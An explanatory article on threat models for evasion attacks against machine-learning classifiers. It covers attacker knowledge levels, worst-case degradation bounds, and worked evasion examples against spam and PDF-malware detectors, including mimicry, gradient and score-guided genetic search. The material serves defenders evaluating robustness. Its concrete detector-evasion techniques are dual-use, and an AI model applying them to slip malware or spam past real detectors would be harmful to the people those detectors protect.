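# Worst-case evasion threat models: what they assume and what their bounds tell a defender

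## Evasion attacks and the levels of attacker knowledge

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, a spammer might add ordinary business words to an advertisement until the filter delivers it, or a malware author might pad a program with harmless code until a scanner passes it. Defenders usually estimate how much damage an attacker could do by simulating attacks on their own classifier and measuring how much worse it performs. The result depends heavily on what the simulated attacker knows. Many defenders assume an attacker who knows a great deal, often more than a real one would, so that the measured loss can serve as an upper estimate of what a real attacker could cause.

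### From an input to a label

A spam filter classifies a message by its features, which are properties that software measures, such as whether a given word occurs. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand into spam and legitimate mail. They extracted almost 290,000 yes-or-no features from these messages. A malware detector also uses features, which may record the operating-system functions that a program's code mentions, found without running the program (static analysis), or what the program does when it runs (dynamic analysis).

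The classifier then combines the features into a single number. Both of Lowd and Meek's filters were linear, meaning that training gives every feature a weight and the filter adds up the weights of the features it finds. One of the two was a naive Bayes filter, in which the weights have a direct meaning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write its score as

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

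where x is the list of feature values, + stands for malicious and − for innocent. Each term of the sum compares how often a feature value turns up in spam with how often it turns up in legitimate mail. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, and odds convert directly into a probability. This is the output probability, or score: the number the classifier gives for how likely an input is to be malicious.

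Suppose a message starts with even odds of being spam and contains one word that is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Ignoring absent words, the odds become ten to one and the output probability is 0.91. If the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail, the probability falls to 0.5. Adding another that is three times as common in legitimate mail lowers it to 0.25.

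The operator chooses the score threshold above which a message is labelled spam. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek chose thresholds at which each filter flagged 10% of the legitimate messages in their test set. They acknowledged that this rate looks high and attributed part of it to volunteers who labelled their mail inconsistently.

A detection rate therefore means little on its own, since a filter that flags everything catches all the spam. Evaluators first fix the false positive rate. They run harmless inputs through the classifier, set the threshold so that the chosen share of them scores above it, and measure the share of malicious inputs that also scores above it. A detection rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier catches 95 of every 100 malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 harmless ones.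 An office that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day would lose 100 of them at a false positive rate of 1% and 1,000 at a rate of 10%.

An evasion attack changes only malicious inputs, so at a fixed threshold it lowers the detection rate without changing the false positive rate. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 60%, the degradation is 35 percentage points.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack leaves the trained classifier unchanged. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts what the classifier learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. That damage affects everyone who relies on the filter, whereas an evasion attack lets through only the messages that the attacker has altered.

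*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, assigning poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks need control of both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to the inputs that should get past the classifier. The distinction is also less clear when a filter keeps retraining on the mail it receives, because a disguised message that gets past it can enter the next training set. A test of evasion leaves out this retraining and holds the trained classifier fixed.

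### Goal, knowledge and capability

The first careful descriptions of an evading attacker came from spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues treated it as a game in which the classifier and the adversary each have costs and gains. Their adversary knew everything, including the filter's probabilities and the features it measured, and could therefore compute the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message through. A year later Lowd and Meek called this assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their own attacker sent messages to a test account behind the filter, saw only which ones it blocked, and for most of the search could change only words from a list, at most 23,000 of the 290,000 features. The search never started in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other filter. More than half of the remaining runs found a disguise whose cost was within 17% of the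 minimum, although with the longest word list the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, extended the subject to learning systems in general. They sorted attacks by whether they influence training, how narrowly they are targeted, and whether they let intrusions through or make the system unusable. Following standard security practice, they assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They thought keeping the features secret might be realistic for systems with few deployments.

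In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) drew on this work to form a general model of the attacker, or threat model, with three parts: a goal, some knowledge of the classifier, and a capability to manipulate data.

The attacker's goal is what the attacker wants to achieve, defined so that an evaluator can measure it. An attacker may want malicious inputs to pass (an integrity violation), legitimate users to lose access (an availability violation), or confidential information to leak (a privacy violation). The attacker may want to get one particular email through, or any spam at all. For a detector, the usual goal is an integrity violation, and a natural measure of success is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier passes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) simulate an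 attacker who pushes the score as low as the allowed changes permit, because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly.

Capability describes what the attacker can alter and by how much. In an evasion attack, the attacker cannot alter the training data, and the application usually imposes further limits. For example, modified malware must still function, and a spam message must still promote its product. Against some detectors, the attacker can increase a feature count but cannot reduce it without breaking the program.

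Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, put all three parts into one expression. Let D_c be the attacker's original samples and Φ(D_c) the set of modified versions that the attacker is able to produce. Let θ stand for what the attacker knows, and let A measure how well a set of modified samples serves the attacker's goal. The optimal attack is then

$$D_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D'_c \in \Phi(D_c)} A(D'_c, \theta)$$

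A represents the attacker's goal, θ the attacker's knowledge and Φ the attacker's capability. A detection rate under attack depends on all three, so two evaluations that differ in any of them measure different things.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four components and write it as θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the feature set, f is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises in training, and w is the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear filter. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only a substitute for that component or an estimate of it. White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks differ in which components have hats.

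| Attacker | Training data | Feature set | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known | (D, X, f, w) |
| Grey-box with surrogate data | substitute | known | known | estimated | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| Grey-box with surrogate learner | substitute | known | substitute | estimated | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| Black-box | substitute | partly known | substitute | estimated | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

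A white-box attacker can compute the score of any input as often as needed without the defender seeing any queries. Biggio and Roli treat this as the setting for worst-case evaluation.

The grey-box attacker knows how the system turns an object into features but lacks the trained parameters. The attacker therefore collects data from a similar source, perhaps labels it by querying the target, and trains a surrogate model on it. An input that fools the surrogate may also fool the target, an effect known as transfer. The surrogate-learner variant covers an attacker who does not know what kind of algorithm the target uses, or who knows but substitutes another because the real one is too awkward to optimise against. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, orders five attack scenarios by increasing attacker knowledge, on the reasoning that a better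 estimate of the classifier lets the attacker succeed with fewer changes.

Black-box attacks are often called "zero-knowledge", but Biggio and Roli object that no workable attack starts from zero. The attacker knows what the classifier is for, as any user does, and must also have some idea of which changes will affect the features. For example, inserting code that never runs into a malicious program has no effect on a detector that relies only on dynamic analysis, which observes what the program does when it runs. To attack such a detector, the attacker has to know, or find out, that it works this way. For image classifiers, everyone knows that the inputs are pixels. The attacker also knows something about the training data, since a network that tells animals apart has learned from pictures of animals. This is why the black-box row of the table contains hats and no blanks. *MalProtect* (2023),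 a study of defences against attackers who query a malware detector, likewise assumes that a zero-knowledge attacker has no information about the target model but knows something about the kind of feature extraction.

### Where usage differs

The four components leave out the classifier's outputs, which an attacker may also have. The 2014 list by Biggio and colleagues included them as a fifth item, the feedback available from the classifier. Feedback has no symbol of its own in the later notation, but it appears in the descriptions of both grey-box and black-box attacks. Attackers with the same θ can therefore differ in what they see from the classifier, since one may see scores, another only labels, and a third nothing.

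Authors disagree about how to classify this difference. Vassilev and colleagues treat the ability to send queries as a capability, separate from knowledge. In their taxonomy, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. They divide black-box evasion into score-based attacks, which use the classifier's confidence, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. They also list knowledge of the feature representation as a common grey-box assumption, which they consider important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate step extracts the features before training. An attacker who knows a malware detector's features and can read its scores therefore fits both the grey-box and the score-based black-box categories.

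Papers draw the line between black-box and grey-box attacks in different places. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, a study of systems that recognise human activity from Wi-Fi signals, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) cite NIST and classify score-based attacks as black-box. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) uses "grey-box" for a range of settings. In one experiment, the attacker knows the exact 491 features the detector uses. In another, a live test, the experimenters made a single addition to a malware sample's source code, and the detector's confidence fell from 98.43% to 88.88%. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021) defines black-box more narrowly, with the attacker learning only the output label. Its grey-box attacker trains a surrogate with the same features and pre-processing as the target.

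The split probably comes partly from the kind of data. In image recognition the features are not secret, so knowing them isn't treated as a separate level of knowledge, and an attacker who sees scores but not parameters seems to have no inside knowledge. In malware detection a defender can try to hide the feature set, so an attacker who knows it already has some inside knowledge.

Even "white-box" is defined inconsistently. Biggio and Roli include knowledge of the training data, as do Vassilev and colleagues in their general NIST definition, which classes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box. Yet in their chapter on white-box evasion, Vassilev and colleagues require knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. Biggio and colleagues' perfect-knowledge attacker, used against PDF malware detectors, knows the features, the type of classifier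 and the trained model, and so would be grey-box under the general NIST definition. The disagreement matters little for evasion, because anyone who has the trained model can compute its scores without the training data.

A new edition may settle some of this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a public draft released on 9 November 2026, again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and focuses on attacks against AI agents. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December. The March 2025 edition remains the latest final one.

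Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that loose definitions of this kind make attacks on image classifiers hard to compare, and they propose dropping the colour names. They describe each source of information separately and rank one above another when the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. For example, scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score.

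The feature-and-score attacker, who is important in malware and spam detection, knows the features and can read the output probability for chosen inputs but does not have the trained parameters. In Biggio and Roli's terms, this is a grey-box attacker, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), with score feedback. A white-box attacker is stronger because they can compute every score that the feature-and-score attacker would have to query. An attacker who knows the features but sees only labels is weaker, since a label shows whether a change crossed the threshold but not how far it moved the score. The feature-and-score attacker is not always stronger or weaker than the grey-box attacker with surrogate data, who knows the learning algorithm, which the feature-and-score attacker may have to guess, but may never see a score.

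Whether an attacker can see a model's scores or labels depends on the deployment. Cloud services often return a confidence value with each prediction, whereas a detector inside a company's own defences may not show an outsider even the label. The number of queries also matters, and in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's description, each source of scores or labels includes a count of the queries the attacker has left.

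## Why a fully informed attacker gives an upper estimate

A test against a fully informed attacker gives an upper estimate because an attacker who knows more can always do at least as well. Suppose one attacker knows a detector's features and another also knows its weights. The second attacker can ignore the weights and run the same attack as the first. The best attack with the weights therefore does at least as much damage as the best attack without them.

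In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the black-box threat model a "strict subset" of the white-box one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a classifier that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but surviving a black-box attack does not show that it would survive a white-box one.

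The argument applies to the best possible attack at each level of knowledge, but attackers do not always carry out the best attack. A clumsy attacker who has the model's weights may do less damage than a skilled one who lacks them.

### A detector with five features

For example, a linear detector might use five yes-or-no features. Features A and B are typical of malware and have weights of +2.0 and +1.2. Features C, D and E are more common in harmless files and have weights of -1.5, -0.9 and -0.3. The detector sums the weights of the features present in a file, adds a constant (the bias) of -1.0, and flags the file if the total is 0 or more.

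A malicious file has features A and B, so it scores 2.0 + 1.2 - 1.0 = 2.2 and the detector catches it. The attacker cannot remove features without breaking the program but may add up to two. That leaves seven versions of the file to choose from:

| Features added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | caught |
| E | 1.9 | caught |
| D | 1.3 | caught |
| D and E | 1.0 | caught |
| C | 0.7 | caught |
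| C and E | 0.4 | caught |
| C and D | -0.2 | evades |

A white-box attacker looks up the weights, adds the two most negative features, C and D, and evades the detector. A grey-box attacker has to estimate the weights from a surrogate model. If feature C rarely appears in the files the attacker collected, the surrogate may give it a weight near zero. The attacker then adds D and E, and the real detector scores the file 1.0 and catches it.

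A better surrogate could have every weight slightly wrong and still rank C and D as the most useful additions. An attacker using it would submit the same file as the white-box attacker and get the same score. An attacker who added two of the three features at random would succeed one time in three. No attacker can get the score below -0.2, however much they know, because the table lists every file they could submit.

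### Worst-case degradation

The same limit applies to a whole test set. Every attacker has to submit one of the allowed versions of each input, and no version does more damage than the most damaging one. Averaging over the inputs gives the worst-case degradation:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(x), y\big)\right]$$

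Here x is an input, y is its true label, Φ(x) is the set of versions the attacker may submit, and f is the classifier. L is the loss, which measures how bad a decision is, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. The first average is the worst-case loss as Carlini and colleagues define it, except that they limit the attacker by the size of the change and Φ(x) allows other kinds of limit too. Subtracting the second average removes the errors the classifier makes without an attack.

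The simplest loss for a detector is 1 when it passes a malicious file and 0 when it catches one, so the average loss, with or without an attack, is the miss rate. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files, but for 350 of those 950, some allowed change would get the file past it. The worst-case attack changes those 350 files and leaves the 50 missed files as they are. The miss rate rises from 5% to 40%, so the worst-case degradation is 35 percentage points. A real attacker who found a working change for only 200 of the 350 files would cause a degradation of 20 points.

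The tester needs the attacker's knowledge of the features, the weights and the threshold to work out which allowed version is the most damaging, but that knowledge does not appear in the formula.

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, define the loss under attack slightly differently, as the largest loss over all the altered test sets an attacker could produce. For a miss rate, the two definitions give the same value, because changing one file does not affect the detector's decision on another. They also point out that the allowed set always includes the unchanged input, since an attacker can choose to do nothing. Worst-case degradation can therefore never be negative.

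The degradation from a particular attack can be negative. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks against 181 image classifiers. One group of defended models was 0.20 percentage points more accurate on images altered by one of these attacks than on unaltered images. An attacker who could compute the models' outputs would have noticed this and left the images unaltered.

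Calculating the maximum is easy for a linear detector with a limit on additions, because the best features to add are always those with the most negative weights. It is much harder in general. As Calzavara and colleagues note, an attacker who can flip K yes-or-no features can produce 2^K versions of every input, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Testers usually search for a damaging version instead of checking them all, and a search can miss the worst one.

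### An upper bound on damage and a lower bound on performance

Researchers state the bound in two ways that can look contradictory but describe the same result. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write that perfect knowledge lets a tester compute "a lower bound on the classifier performance". Biggio and Roli write that it provides "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation". In the example of the 1,000 malicious files, a degradation of at most 35 points means a detection rate of at least 60% under attack.

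The upper estimate is empirical, meaning that it comes from attacks run on a particular test set. If those attacks missed the worst version of some files, the measured degradation is smaller than the true maximum, and a real attacker could exceed the measured figure.

Biggio and colleagues call the perfect-knowledge setting "potentially too pessimistic", since a real attacker will often know less. How pessimistic it is depends on how much the missing knowledge would have helped the attacker, which varies widely across experiments.

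In their earlier study of PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues found that perfect knowledge of the detector helped an attacker only slightly more than limited knowledge. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, described each by how often certain keywords occurred, and fixed the false positive rate at 0.5%. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. With perfect knowledge, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and succeeded only slightly less often. The best attack on the linear detector raises the count of the keyword with the most helpful weight until it reaches a cap, then moves on to the next. A surrogate is probably good enough if the attacker can use it to identify those few keywords, even if its weights are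 inaccurate.

Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, found a much larger gap for systems that detect attacks on a car's internal network. Knowing the exact model helped the attacker far more than having the training data, which helped only slightly more than knowing nothing.

The gap between grey-box and white-box attackers can also depend on what the attacker wants and how much they may change. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) studies regression models that also estimate their uncertainty, so its results may not carry over to detectors. It reports that the two attackers had similar results at low intensities when trying to shift the average prediction, but the grey-box attacker fell well behind above an intensity of 0.3. The grey-box attacker failed at every intensity when the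 aim was to quadruple the variance without changing the average.

### Conditions for the bound

A white-box test gives an upper bound on a real attacker's success if the simulated and real attackers have the same allowed changes, goal and target model, and if the simulation finds the strongest attack possible under those conditions.

The bound also holds if the real attacker can make fewer changes than the simulated one. In the five-feature example, it covers an attacker who may add only one feature, and that attacker fails. It does not cover an attacker who can rewrite the program so that feature B disappears, because the table contains no files without B. Comparing a white-box attacker who may add 10 keywords with a black-box attacker who may add 50 would show little about the value of knowledge, because their limits differ too. Biggio and colleagues gave both of their attackers the same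 limits and the same goal, so the difference in success came from what each one knew.

Carlini and colleagues note that if a published defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance, an attack that exceeds that size does not disprove the claim. The attack may still show that the claim has little practical value.

The attacker's goal matters because the best attack for one purpose may be poor for another. An attacker who pushes the score as low as possible gives what Biggio and colleagues call a worst-case bound, because the lowest reachable score determines whether any allowed version of the file can evade detection at a given threshold. In the five-feature example that score is -0.2, so a threshold of -0.2 or lower would catch every version of the file but would also flag more harmless files. An attack that stops at the first version to fall below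 the threshold may not find the lowest score, since another allowed version may score lower.

When an image classifier has more than two labels, an attacker may want it to give one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal, so a bound for untargeted attacks covers targeted ones as well. Athalye and colleagues therefore consider untargeted attacks harder for a defender to rule out.

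A bound also applies only to one trained model with one threshold. If retraining changed the weight of feature C from -1.5 to -1.2, adding C and D would give a score of 0.1 and the detector would catch all seven versions. If retraining changed it to -2.0 instead, adding C and E would also evade detection. Either way, the operator would have to rerun the test.

Finding the maximum is the condition testers most often fail to meet. Athalye and colleagues suggest a check that follows from the ordering. If a black-box attack does better than the white-box attack on the same model, the white-box attack has not found the maximum. A certificate avoids the problem by proving a limit that no allowed change can exceed, even if nobody has found the worst change.

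### Reasons for assuming the worst

The assumption of a fully informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble" (translation used in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret, and users can replace it if it is stolen. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

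Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even against a black-box attacker. A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret if it behaves like a key, meaning that the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that a classifier draws afresh for each input meet both requirements. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

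Athalye and colleagues likewise assume a white-box attacker who knows the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of any random numbers, but not the numbers drawn for a particular input. Against a randomised classifier, this attacker maximises the average loss over the random draws.

A detector's weights make a poor secret key, partly because replacing them means retraining, and a detector retrained on similar data will probably resemble the old one. An attacker can also learn the weights through queries. If the five-feature detector returned its raw scores, an attacker could recover the weights of C, D and E by submitting the original file and then three copies, each with one of those features added.

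Features are even harder to replace, since changing them usually means redesigning the detector. Biggio and colleagues warn that the necessary secrecy may be impractical and that relying on unjustified secrets can be catastrophic. They note that evaluators therefore often assume an attacker who knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

A white-box bound remains valid after a leak because the tester already assumed the attacker knows everything. A bound that depends on secret weights stops applying as soon as someone copies them, and the operator may not find out for months.

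An operator can keep a detector's weights secret and still test it as if they were public. The resulting bound does not count any protection that secrecy adds. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) interprets Kerckhoffs's principle as a warning against relying mainly on secrecy, and accepts secrecy as one measure among several.

Park and Park go further and argue that secrecy can make a system less safe. In their game-theoretic model, hackers choose which systems to search for vulnerabilities, and only closed systems have a search cost. Well-meaning hackers report what they find, and malicious ones exploit it. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a discovery, so they are more willing to bear the cost and are overrepresented among those searching closed systems. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a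 closed system than in an open one. The result requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. It also depends on the owner being able to fix a flaw once someone reports it, which is often possible with ordinary software but harder with a classifier that thousands of different altered inputs can fool.

Fenaux and colleagues argue the opposite. They consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because owners guard their parameters closely, and they argue that query limits can stop most black-box attacks. They also measured how much an owner gains by hiding whether a model has been defended against altered inputs. An attacker who doesn't know this has to guess which kind of surrogate to use.

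The secret turned out to be worth very little. With one strong attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the models misclassified the following shares of images:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The owner does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses. An attacker can work this out and use a defended surrogate, so announcing the defence tells them nothing new. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. The only secret here was whether the model was defended, which an attacker could usually guess. Weights are much harder to guess, and the car experiments suggest that hiding them can make a large difference.

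White-box testing is still useful when real attackers don't have the weights, because a single test can cover all of them if it meets the conditions. A tester who tried to match real attackers would need a separate test for each surrogate, each set of stolen data and each query limit, and could still miss the one that mattered. According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but the main reason to study them is to test against worst-case adversaries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that the white-box setting has also become the most common in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks.

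A worst-case test can also cover accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. If a powerful attacker tries to cause the failure and cannot, that is much stronger evidence that it will not happen by chance.

### What a test with features and scores covers

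Many evaluations assume an attacker who knows a good deal about the detector but not its weights. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026), a recent example, describes a malware detector made up of several AI agents that share a knowledge base. The simulated attacker understands the architecture and can query the detector repeatedly, seeing both the label and a confidence score, but has no access to the weights, the agents' prompts or the knowledge base. A detection rate measured under those assumptions can serve as a lower bound for outsiders who probe the detector in this way, but not for a former employee who kept a copy of the prompts.

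The same limit applies to any bound based on a simulated attacker who knows the features and sees scores. The bound covers only attackers whose information the simulated attacker has or could work out. This includes an attacker who knows the features but sees only labels, as long as the simulated attacker knows the threshold and has at least as many queries. It also includes an attacker who has to guess some of the features. The bound does not cover an attacker who has a copy of the weights or more queries. It may also not cover one who has the training data, even if that attacker never sees a score, because the data can reveal things that a limited number of queries would not.

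The difference can be large. Suppose an attacker can add up to two of 1,000 features to a malicious file, and exactly one pair would get the file past a linear detector. A white-box attacker finds the pair immediately by sorting the weights. A feature-and-score attacker with 50 queries can try at most 100 of the features and, without knowing which are likely to help, has only about a 1 in 100 chance of trying both features in the pair. A test with this attacker would nearly always record the file as caught, even though an allowed change would evade the detector.

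Fenaux and colleagues found a gap of this kind in published research on transfer attacks. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, even when the target was defended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.61 percentage points. An attacker who knew or guessed that the target was defended, and chose a matching surrogate, lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much.

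## What features and output probabilities are worth to an attacker

An attacker who knows a detector's features knows which changes to a file can affect the decision. If the attacker can also read the output probability, they can see how much each change helped, even when the label stays the same. Enough queries can make up for not having the weights, so the value of each piece of knowledge depends largely on how many queries it saves.

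### What the features reveal

Suppose the attacker in the five-feature example can think of 1,000 things to add to the malicious file, and only three of them are features C, D and E. The other 997 have no effect on the score. The only pair of additions that evades the detector is C and D. An attacker who knows the features has three pairs to consider, while one who doesn't know them has 499,500.

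Knowing the features also lets the attacker train a useful surrogate. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested how much this helps an attacker against PDFrate, a public website that checked PDF files for malware. PDFrate used a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees each voted on a file, and reported the percentage that voted "malicious". It had 202 features, such as the file's size and the number of fonts. Its published documentation described 135 of them, and Šrndić and Laskov's software could alter 68.

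Researchers altered 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%, in four scenarios. The attacker knew the documented features in all four.

| Scenario | What else the attacker knew | Best attack | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | nothing | gradient | about 33% |
| FC | the type of classifier and its settings | mimicry | 37% |
| FT | the training data | gradient | 29% |
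| FTC | both | mimicry | 28% |

The mimicry attack copies the feature values of a harmless file. The gradient attack calculates which changes lower a surrogate's score fastest, while keeping the file similar to harmless ones. It does not work on a random forest, whose score changes in jumps, so it was unavailable when the surrogate was also a random forest. This is why scenario FC looks worse for the attacker than scenario F. The mimicry attack alone improved as the attacker knew more, with the median falling from about 42% in F to 37% in FC and 28% in FTC.

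Most of the fall in the score therefore came in the scenario where the attacker knew least. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that the features mattered most, followed by the training data. Their experiment does not measure the value of the features directly, because every attacker in it knew them. PDFrate was also an easy target in one respect, because it counted inserted content that PDF readers skip.

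The attacker prepared every file offline and sent only the finished versions to PDFrate, so the website's scores served only to measure the result. Without those scores as a guide, the attacker could badly misjudge progress. In scenario FC, the attacker's own random forest gave the altered files a median score of 18%, about half the median from PDFrate. With the real training data, the two medians were almost the same, at 29% and 28%.

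A list of features is also less useful to an attacker when the features depend on one another, because the attacker can't set each one independently. For one file, the gradient attack's target values included an author's name with a length of zero that also contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The name in the finished file had 11 characters.

### What a score adds

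To turn its total z into a probability, the five-feature detector can use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.5 when the total is 0. An attacker who queries the original file and then adds one feature at a time sees the following:

| Features added | Output probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | malicious |
| C | 0.67 | malicious |
| D | 0.79 | malicious |
| E | 0.87 | malicious |

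The attacker uses the three probes to rank the features, then adds C and D, which lowers the probability to 0.45. If the attacker had seen only the labels, the same probes would have shown only that no single addition is enough.

The advantage grows with the number of features. If the attacker could add any two of 100 features, they could find the best pair with 101 score queries, one for the original file and one for each feature added alone. With only labels, they might have to test all 4,950 pairs. This works because the effects of features in a linear detector add up. In a decision tree, one feature may matter only when another is present, so the attacker would have to measure again after each change.

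For inputs that can vary smoothly, such as the brightness of a pixel, the same procedure estimates the gradient, which shows how fast the score changes with each feature. If s(x) is the score of input x, and e_i stands for a change of one unit in feature i alone, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x)}{h}$$

for a small step h. A white-box attacker calculates the whole gradient from the model's parameters without any queries. The score-based attacker needs one query per feature plus one for the starting point, and has to repeat them after moving. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, describe later methods that save queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions, or that skip the gradient and search at random. Some of these attacks fool an image classifier in fewer than 100 queries.

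Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used scores to guide a search through altered PDF files. Their attacker had only a rough idea of the features. The search, a form of genetic programming, started with 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious file. It ran each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that the malware still worked, and got the copy's score from the classifier. It kept the copies with lower scores and randomly changed them again, for up to 20 generations. To speed up the search on the next file, it reused changes that had already worked.

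They tested the search on 500 malicious files, or seeds, that two classifiers both caught. One classifier was a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov built from the 135 documented features. The other was Hidost, which uses 6,087 features describing a file's internal structure and was designed to resist evasion. For each classifier, the search turned all 500 seeds into files that evaded detection and stayed malicious. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost, with most of that time spent running the sandbox.

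Some of the successful changes were trivial. Inserting ordinary pages into one file lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The most important change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Most malware in the training data contained no fonts, because attackers had no reason to include text, so the classifier had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware.

### When scores give little guidance

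Scores help an attacker only if the attacker's available changes can alter them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a Windows malware detector that its operator retrains every month to keep up with new malware. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. The black-box attacker knew what type of features the detector used and could read its score, but did not know the training data, the learning algorithm or the weights. The attacker used the published attack MalGuise, which rearranges parts of a program without changing what it does and uses the score to choose the next change.

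The attack succeeded on 12.9% of the malware that the detector had caught, averaged across five monthly tests and false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think the newer detector largely ignores small local changes to the image, which would make its scores little help to the search in choosing what to try next.

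The white-box attacker, who had the weights, succeeded every time, 87 percentage points more often than the black-box attacker. The two attackers could also make different changes, so this difference does not measure how much the weights helped. The white-box attacker could alter every pixel of the image slightly, whether or not a working program could produce that image. The black-box attacker had to change a real program and could increase its size by at most 5%.

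One hardened version shows how this mismatch can mislead a defender. After training on altered images, the detector let through only 3.2% of malware under the white-box attack it had trained for, but MalGuise still succeeded 13.8% of the time. The white-box result was therefore not an upper bound on the black-box attacker's success, because the white-box attack did not cover the changes MalGuise makes. The versions trained against MalGuise also still failed every time under the white-box attack.

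### Why unlimited queries are as good as the weights

With yes-or-no features, a file has a finite number of allowed versions. An attacker with unlimited queries could submit all of them, read the exact scores and use the version with the lowest score, without working out the weights. A white-box attacker could do no better, since both choose from the same versions.

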